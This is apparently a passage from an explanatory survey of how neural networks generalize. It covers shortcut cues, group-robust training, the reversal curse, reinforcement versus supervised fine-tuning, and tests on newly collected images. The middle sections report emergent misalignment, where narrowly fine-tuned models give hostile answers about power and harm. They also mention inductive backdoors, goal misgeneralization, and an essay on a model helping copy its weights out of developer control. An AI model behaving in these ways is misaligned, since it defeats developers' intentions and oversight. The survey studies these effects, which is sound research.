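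*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined another cue, word overlap. When the first sentence of a pair contains every word of the second, it usually implies the second. In the MultiNLI training data, this was true of 2,158 such pairs and false of 261. The researchers built a test called HANS in which this is true of only half the pairs. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "the judge thanked the lawyer" but does not imply it. BERT and three other models nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second, so they were almost perfect on the pairs where this was true and mostly far below chance on the others. The models did much better when the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, so the models' design had not prevented them from learning the difference.

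In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

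With the same data, network and training method each time, which rule the model learned still depended partly on chance, and the ordinary test score gave almost no indication of which one it was. Experiments that train a single network per condition can therefore be misleading, since a difference between two conditions may be no larger than the difference between two random seeds.

### Retraining the last layer

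A network that relies on the background may not have learned what birds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe a simple way to tell which in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then froze everything except the last layer, which only weighs and adds the features that earlier layers compute. They retrained that layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75 to about 93 percent, matching the best methods that train the whole network with group labels.

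The earlier layers must therefore have computed features that distinguish the birds. But the network may have learned these features before it was trained on Waterbirds, because it was first trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird categories.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found much smaller gains with networks that started from random weights. In eight of their nine datasets, each rare group had only eight training images. They had no held-out images to spare, so they retrained the last layer on images the network had already trained on. The network already classified most of these correctly, so there was almost no error left to correct. In the ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, every group had at least 93 training images, and the network still got 18 percent of the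 retraining images wrong. Retraining the last layer there raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 percent, more than any other method in the study.

Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers keep the core feature and the misleading cue separable. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) measured how strongly individual units depend on such cues. It found that the cues and core features were only partly separated, and that the degree of separation varied with the type of network. Retraining should therefore work better on some types of network than on others.

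### Repairs that use group labels

The oldest fix is reweighting, which makes rare groups count more in training. To give every group in Waterbirds the same total weight, each image of a waterbird on land must count as much as 62 images of landbirds on land. Reweighting has little effect on a large network that fits all its training data, because an error near zero stays near zero whatever its weight.

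Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it at each update by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta=0.01$, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's for 100 updates, its weight grows by a factor of 2.7 relative to the other's. The weights therefore depend on the network's current loss on each group, not only on group size.

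Like reweighting, group DRO works poorly if the network can memorize the rare examples. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on the portraits was 41.1 percent, the same as with ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, raised it to 86.7 percent. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered it to 37.8 percent, because a network that cannot fit every example makes errors on the rare group first. A further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss of a group with $n$ examples, because small groups are easier to memorize. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

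The table gives worst-group accuracy after the researchers had tuned each method separately.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Portraits (blond hair) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting, which is simpler than group DRO, produced most of the gain on images. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than training without reweighting, apparently because it overemphasized one rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0 to 93.5 percent.

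All of this requires someone to have noticed the cue and labelled the training images for it, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Fazla and Hashemi's data pruning method is meant to avoid the need for such labels. It first trains a deliberately biased network by giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it. A second network then learns with the logarithms of the first one's probabilities added to its own scores. If the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 5 percent chance of being a waterbird, the second network has to outweigh a difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9, so it must learn from the bird. Each network gives every image a difficulty score, and the algorithm uses both scores to choose a small training set. Fazla and Hashemi report that ordinary training on 10 percent of Waterbirds, chosen this way, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percent.

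Pruning removes the abundant examples that reward the network for using the cue. But the choice of examples matters more than their number. Fazla and Hashemi cite a finding that even a few examples that pair a simple cue with a difficult core feature can make a network rely mainly on the cue.

### Repairs when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour, but did not test pruning or plain reweighting. They supplied true group labels to every method that needs them. The images included faces with a watermark and tissue samples whose colour varied by hospital. The table shows the results averaged over all nine datasets, and its second column gives the mean accuracy of the four groups.

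| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalizing sensitivity to the cue (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Adding corrected images (CFKD) | 84.1% | 63.4% |

P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes that direction. RR-ClArC instead trains the network further with a penalty for changes in its output along that direction. CFKD alters each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true category has not changed, the network must have responded to something irrelevant. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

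CFKD's lead is partly due to the set-up. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so CFKD had information about the rare cases that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. On one version of the tissue images, CFKD did not raise the mean and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

With so few rare examples, even choosing the best version of a repair was unreliable. In eight of the datasets, the validation set (the images used to compare versions) had two images per rare group, so a method could score only 0, 50 or 100 percent on such a group. Finding the groups automatically was even harder. Delzer and Bender used a technique that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the network, but it gave no usable labels on four of the nine datasets. For one set of watermarked faces, it assigned 30 images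 to a rare group, but only six belonged there.

### Cues in the fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have since added misleading cues to the data used to turn a general language model into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics problems, instructions with constraints and questions about a document, with the cue in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with two preference-based methods, which learn from comparisons or ratings of answers. The models often, but not always, performed worse when more examples contained the cue. The preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with long and complex context, so neither kind of training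 protected against the cues in general.

A reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and developers then train a language model to get high scores. If the reward model has learned a cue, the language model learns to produce it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such cues, including length, jargon and flattery, with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of them. The reward models gave the answer with more of the cue a higher score in over 60 percent of pairs. Their rankings differed from those of human judges in 39.4 percent of pairs, and further training on pairs in which the answer with more of the cue was worse reduced this to 32.5 percent. Adding counterexamples had worked much better for BERT on HANS, but there each pair had a definite right answer. A longer answer is sometimes better, so a reward model cannot simply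 learn to ignore length.

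## What models infer from narrow further training

Fine-tuning takes a model that already has many abilities and trains it further on a small dataset. Many rules fit such a dataset, some broader than others. A model that learns to write insecure code could change only how it writes code, or it could become careless about everything. A model that learns a sentence about a person could store the words in that order, or it could store a fact that it can use in other ways. Researchers test which of these a model learned by asking it questions that the new data did not cover.

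### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, on short sentences about them. The name always came before the description for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and always after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

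When a question followed the training order, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50.0 percent of the time. Descriptions are harder to match word for word, which explains part of the difference. When the question reversed the order, the scores fell to zero for names and 0.1 percent for descriptions. To check for an association too weak to produce the name, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and to a random name from the dataset, and found no detectable difference. Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help, nor did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

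The researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and they found signs of it in knowledge about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 percent of the celebrities they asked about, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33 percent of the pairs, although they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. This evidence is weaker because the pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, and because the researchers did not know how often each order occurred in its training data.

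Reversing a fact is not always valid. "Dogs are mammals" does not imply that mammals are dogs, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a test which only swaps the two terms may count a mistake as correct. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each fit only one person. The models also had the necessary logic, since GPT-4 easily reverses such a statement when it is in the prompt.

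The training method offers a simpler explanation. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a sentence of the form "A is B" trains it to produce B after A, but not A after B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by changing what the model had to predict. In one method, the model saw a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and then had to produce the full sentence, so when A was hidden, it had to recover A from B. Trained this way, a 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 correctly answered 45.0 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to zero.

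The researchers also looked at how the repaired models stored the facts. If a model stored a fact once for both directions, its activations should be similar when it retrieves A from B and B from A, but they were far apart. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on differences between activations to see whether the step from a fact to its reverse had a recognizable direction in activation space. In Gemma, the classifier could not tell this step from the step to an unrelated fact. The model had apparently stored a second entry for the reversed question without learning a general operation for reversing facts. However, a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the two entries.

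A developer can also add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on a reversed copy that kept names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that collecting more text will not remove the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven. Even in trillions of tokens, many facts are rare and may occur in only one order.

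### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting all or much of the dataset into its prompt. On the reversed questions about invented celebrities, the model was nearly perfect with the facts in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

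That score is worse than it looks, because the test offered four names and guessing would give 25 percent. The training data also contained celebrities whose names did appear after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description. So it had correctly learned a general pattern in the training data, which names come at the end of a sentence, but that pattern didn't help it answer the question.

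Fine-tuning did better when word associations happened to support the right conclusion. In a test of syllogisms with invented words, fine-tuned models scored above chance, though models that had the premises in the prompt did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" makes "All X include Z" more likely by association alone. The same association can produce an invalid conclusion if "some" replaces "all".

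Another dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, and the model may have reached them through related facts. For example, a model that learns "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds through wings, even if it never reverses the first statement. Questions about a category remained difficult with either method when the only training fact about it was its parent category.

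To improve fine-tuning, the researchers then put the training documents in a language model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of them, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often worked better than having the original documents in the prompt. All the information in the added sentences already followed from the originals, but it was now in a form that next-token training could use.

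All the main results come from one model, and most of them rely on invented words, which may interfere with reasoning over a long prompt. But the failure after fine-tuning and the success in the prompt have both appeared in several models.

### Broad changes from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions about power, harm and social views, topics far removed from the training data. They called this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

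*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the fine-tuned models could still refuse direct harmful requests while their answers to open questions got worse. A general loss of refusals therefore does not explain the change. So the effect of the fine-tuning differs from that of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

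Other researchers have reproduced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. A second paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), describes further broad effects of narrow data.

Emergent misalignment can even result from a single "rank-1 LoRA adapter", which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a very simple correction to one weight matrix $W$:

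$$W' = W + uv^{\top}.$$

The correction measures how far the incoming activations point in direction $v$ and adds a corresponding multiple of $u$ to the output. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, it has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. It plausibly makes the model rely more on patterns it already learned from ordinary text, which includes plenty of bad advice, because a change this small is unlikely to contain new opinions on many subjects.

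Simplicity bias could explain why the change is broad. "Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine and otherwise answer as before", and the fine-tuning data contain no examples from other subjects, where the shorter rule would increase the loss. Soligo and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

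Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This is some evidence that the broad change does not depend on one particular schedule, though varying the schedule does not cover every way of training. The effect was also uneven across questions, and the original model's activations on a question helped to predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, as would be expected if a shared internal change caused both the bad advice and the broader misalignment.

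Reversing a fact was a larger step for the models than going from insecure code to opinions about power, though to a person it seems much smaller. A likely reason is that how broadly a lesson applies depends on which internal mechanisms the training changes. An association from a name to a description may have little effect on answers to other questions, whereas a change in the general character of the answers can affect all of them. If so, the logical distance between the training data and a new question is a poor guide to whether the lesson will carry over.

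### When the skill transfers but the goal does not

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions or answers and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Different goals can fit the same rewards, just as different rules can fit the same labelled examples. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a game in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a model for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarcer than boxes during training but more plentiful in the test. The model competently collected many keys in the test, although there were too few boxes to use most of them.

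A player with $k$ keys and $b$ available boxes can open at most $\min(k,b)$ boxes. In a training level with 3 keys and 10 boxes, every key can open a box, so a model that treats keys as rewards in themselves loses nothing. In a test level with 10 keys and 3 boxes, any keys collected after the third are worthless.

Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where a model competently pursues an unintended goal under new conditions. In capability misgeneralization, the model acts incompetently. Developers should respond to the two differently. Suppose a model plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions would make it more capable in unfamiliar surroundings, but if it scores keys above boxes, they would only help it collect useless keys more efficiently.

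Collecting keys is also a shortcut in the same sense as for image classifiers, because the link between keys and reward held only in training. Calling it a goal adds a claim about the model's internal workings. Ngo and colleagues define a model as planning towards a goal only if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them and consistently uses those predictions to choose what to do. A model that moved towards any visible key by habit would behave much the same in this game. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far existing models plan in this sense.

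An obvious remedy is to include levels with more keys than boxes in the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on an internet forum, similarly proposes training future AI systems on difficult decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. The essay uses forks to illustrate degrees of unfamiliarity. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between the training examples, but a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is far outside their range. The essay reports no experiments, and it concedes that a strong reasoner might reject a taught goal that conflicts with the rest of its training.

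### Selection among existing behaviours

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case in which training on some questions destroys performance on identical ones. They defined two policies, Alice and Bob, for answering multiple-choice science questions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name to show which policy the model is using.

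They first fine-tuned a small, one-billion-weight Gemma model on 1,500 examples, half from each policy. Under either label, the model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. Next they trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, and its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

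The researchers explain this with a model of selection. Suppose the system uses policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and that this policy earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training questions. The overall average reward is $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$. They write the probabilities as

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}},$$

so that training can adjust the numbers $\eta_i$ freely. The slope of the average reward with respect to $\eta_i$ is then

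$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \eta_i}=w_i(r_i-\bar r).$$

Training therefore raises $\eta_i$ for policies that earn more than average and lowers it for the others. If Alice is right 60 percent of the time under label A and Bob always refuses, the average reward starts at 0.3. Alice's slope is $0.5\times(0.6-0.3)=0.15$ and Bob's is $-0.15$. Eventually only Alice remains, with 60 percent accuracy under label A and zero under label B. In preliminary runs, the researchers sampled answers according to their probabilities, and accuracy under label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as predicted. Accuracy started higher in the main results because the researchers always took the most probable next token, which magnified small imbalances between the policies.

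The equation also covers ties. If two policies both earn the highest reward $r^*$, the difference between their $\eta$ values grows at the rate $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$. As long as some worse policy keeps the average below $r^*$, the policy that was more common at the start increases its lead. Because both earn the same training reward, the starting model determines which one becomes dominant, and therefore how the trained model behaves under other conditions.

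One experiment that shows this effect fine-tuned a model on a mix of three policies, which were to answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These policies made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the data. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model used the 2025 policy 81 percent of the time, although the 2026 policy would have earned just as much reward. The ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy rose from 3 to 1 in the data to at least 4 to 1. Further training on 2026 questions raised use of the 2026 policy to 96 percent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so repeatedly training on the latest questions did not prepare the model for the next year's.

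In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each policy answered under three labels and refused under the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under exactly those three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. The basic result also held in other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and when two different collections of questions replaced the artificial labels. It largely held when the language of the reasoning replaced the policies' names.

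The researchers stress that the set-up is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They taught the model to refuse half the time, and none of the policies answered every question, so selection could not produce a generally helpful model. They also treat the policies as fixed in their argument, although ordinary training can alter the behaviours themselves. They had difficulty combining their more realistic variations in one experiment. They did establish that reinforcement learning can remove a working ability under conditions not used in training, even when the questions are identical. How often this happens in practice depends on whether ordinary models contain similar conditional behaviours.

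### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*SFT memorizes, RL generalizes*, the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, is a widely repeated claim about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). As a general law, it conflicts with the experiments above. The key-collecting model and the Alice model both failed after RL. Lampinen and colleagues got good generalization from SFT once the training data explicitly included more of its own implications. Emergent misalignment also results from SFT, and it is clearly not memorization. The claim may still describe a common tendency.

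In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics dataset, one with each method, and repeated this with a second model. They tested the models on new mathematics problems and on five general tests of science, health and common sense. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the last column averages the five general tests.

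| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) | Five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 38.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 32.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 53.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 40.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 55.6 |

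Reinforcement learning did better in every column, but the supervised models' scores on new mathematics problems still rose by 29 to 42 points, so "memorizes" is the wrong word for them. Their weakness was getting worse at other subjects, which researchers usually call forgetting. This decline was uneven, with nearly all of the smaller model's loss on the general tests coming from SciQ and about three quarters of the larger model's coming from CommonsenseQA.

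The two methods also differed in whose solutions the model learned from, not only in the form of feedback. Supervised fine-tuning made the model imitate a teacher's full solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers among solutions that the model wrote itself. The forgetting could therefore come from imitating another model's style. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions would help to separate this effect from the effect of the feedback.

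Shi and colleagues compared the models internally using a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models as combinations of a few shared features at a time. Each feature has separate output weights for each model, and the relative size of these weights shows how strongly the feature belongs to each one. Most features belonged about equally to the original and the fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning produced many more features that were almost exclusive to one of the two than reinforcement learning did. These features appeared early in training and then stayed, while the most distinctive features under reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training. A larger internal change fits with more forgetting, but this comparison alone does not show that one caused the other.

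The researchers therefore tried to change performance by adjusting the features. They collected test questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model on these questions in all five tests. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting them to zero in the trained models made 14 to 46 percent of the answers wrong again. Setting them to a high value in the original models corrected 12.5 to 55.6 percent of the answers.

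If the original model can answer after such a simple intervention, it probably already had the relevant knowledge. This agrees with a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues, cited by Barzdukas and colleagues, that reinforcement learning may mostly make existing reasoning abilities more likely to appear. The smaller model's jump on CommonsenseQA looks like an example. Its original score of 20.1 percent is about what guessing among five options would give, and training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught it common sense.

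But the choice of questions exaggerates the effect of the interventions. The original models had answered all of these questions wrong and the trained models had answered them all right, so any disturbance could move the scores only in the expected direction. On a test with four options, random guessing would correct about 25 percent of the original model's answers, and several of the reported gains are below that. Gains of 38 and 55.6 percent on SciQ are harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues also found consistent effects on two tests that they had not used to choose the features. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they selected.

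## Image and medical classifiers tested on newly collected data

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to change, such as the background behind a bird or the label on a question. New photographs, or X-rays from another hospital, differ from the training data in many ways at once, and not all of the differences are known. Tests on such data measure how much accuracy models lose under changes that occur in practice. They provide weaker evidence about why accuracy falls, because the researchers did not control what changed.

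### A rebuilt test set

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images and kept the designs that scored best, so the winning designs might have suited the peculiarities of those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given category. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10.

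Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Repeated use of the old test set is also an unlikely cause, because later models had been tuned to that set for longer and so should have gained little on the new one. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues grant that reuse could still have caused an equal drop in accuracy for all models.

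"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that the new images were slightly harder to classify than the original ones. To test how much the selection of images matters, the researchers built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. On average, 71 percent of crowd workers picked an original test image as an example of its category.

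| Selection rule | Average share of workers who picked the image | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the collection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as accuracy varied across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study. The match in the first row was probably imperfect. With only ten or so workers per image, a high share is partly luck. The selected images might get a lower share from other workers and be harder than the 73 percent suggests.

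### One scale of difficulty

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a regular drop. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

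$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, leaves only the fraction in brackets, which is linear in $s$. If we plot the probit of each classifier's accuracy on one test set against the probit of its accuracy on another, the points therefore lie on a straight line. If the test sets differ only in mean difficulty, every classifier's probit is lower by the same amount on the harder one. A drop of 0.34 reproduces three very different ImageNet results to within about one percentage point.

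| Classifier | Old test set | New test set, predicted | New test set, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, among the best in the study | 82.9% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 23.5% | 24.1% |

Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. It explains the pattern but does not identify what makes an image difficult. They suggest object size, photographic filters or unusual poses as possible causes, but do not test them. In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, people found the new images no harder than the old ones, even among the images that were hardest for the classifiers.

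### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other kinds of data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on OOD data, with both on the probit scale. For 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, a straight line explained 99.6 percent of the variation. For satellite photographs, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, a line explained 98.4 percent. Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the number of training examples usually moved a model along the line. On CIFAR-10, older methods, such as classifying an image by its nearest neighbours, followed the same line as neural networks.

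Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues do not predict this, because they only limit how far the two accuracies can differ. Miller and colleagues therefore prove a result for a special case. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. In the new data, the distance between the clouds is $\alpha$ times as large and the spread $\gamma$ times as large, and the class centres also move a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction satisfies

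$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the movement hardly affects the classifier's output. With 100,000 dimensions, 95 percent confidence and $\beta=\gamma\sigma$, the right-hand side is 0.009, which corresponds to less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

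The theorem requires the direction of change to be unrelated to what the classifier uses. This condition fails if the classifier relies on a cue that reverses in the new data. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relation can also fail when an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A linear relation is therefore more likely when the new data differ in ways that have little to do with the learned features.

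### CLIP and varied training images

Because accuracies on old and new data rise together, a better score on new data may only reflect a generally better model. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model lies above the line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)),$$

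where $\beta$ is now the function that predicts new accuracy from old for ordinary models. An ordinary model with 75 percent on the old ImageNet test gets about 63 percent on the rebuilt one. A model that scored 75 and 69 percent would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first family of models to achieve gains of about this size. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web to their accompanying text. This lets it classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions of the categories, without training on ImageNet labels.

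Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's gain in effective robustness. The number of images alone could not explain it, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained one network on the text and another on the ordinary labels. The network trained on text stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models. They also converted the captions of 15 million images into category labels by simple word matching. Training on these labels without a language model matched CLIP's method on the same images. They conclude that the variety of the images is the main cause, and that language helped indirectly by removing the need to label such varied images by hand.

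The networks trained on recovered text scored at most 31.5 percent on ImageNet, far below the original CLIP, so the result might not hold for stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences from ordinary models explains its robustness. Varied training images may teach a network features that work under more conditions, or they may make the tests more familiar by including similar sketches and odd viewpoints. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that CLIP-like models steadily lose effective robustness during fine-tuning on a narrower dataset.

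### Equal scores at one hospital

In some medical data, a model's accuracy on familiar sources does not reliably predict its accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital not included in training. Models that were 95 percent accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent accurate on images from the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

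Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several rules a model will learn. For the copies of BERT, the random seed alone made a large difference. Here, the designs still differed greatly when each was averaged over ten training runs, so the choice of design mattered too. Random alterations to the training images reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

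In other cases, models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example by giving some weight to irrelevant features, and this may do little harm until those features change.

### Reversals hidden in the average

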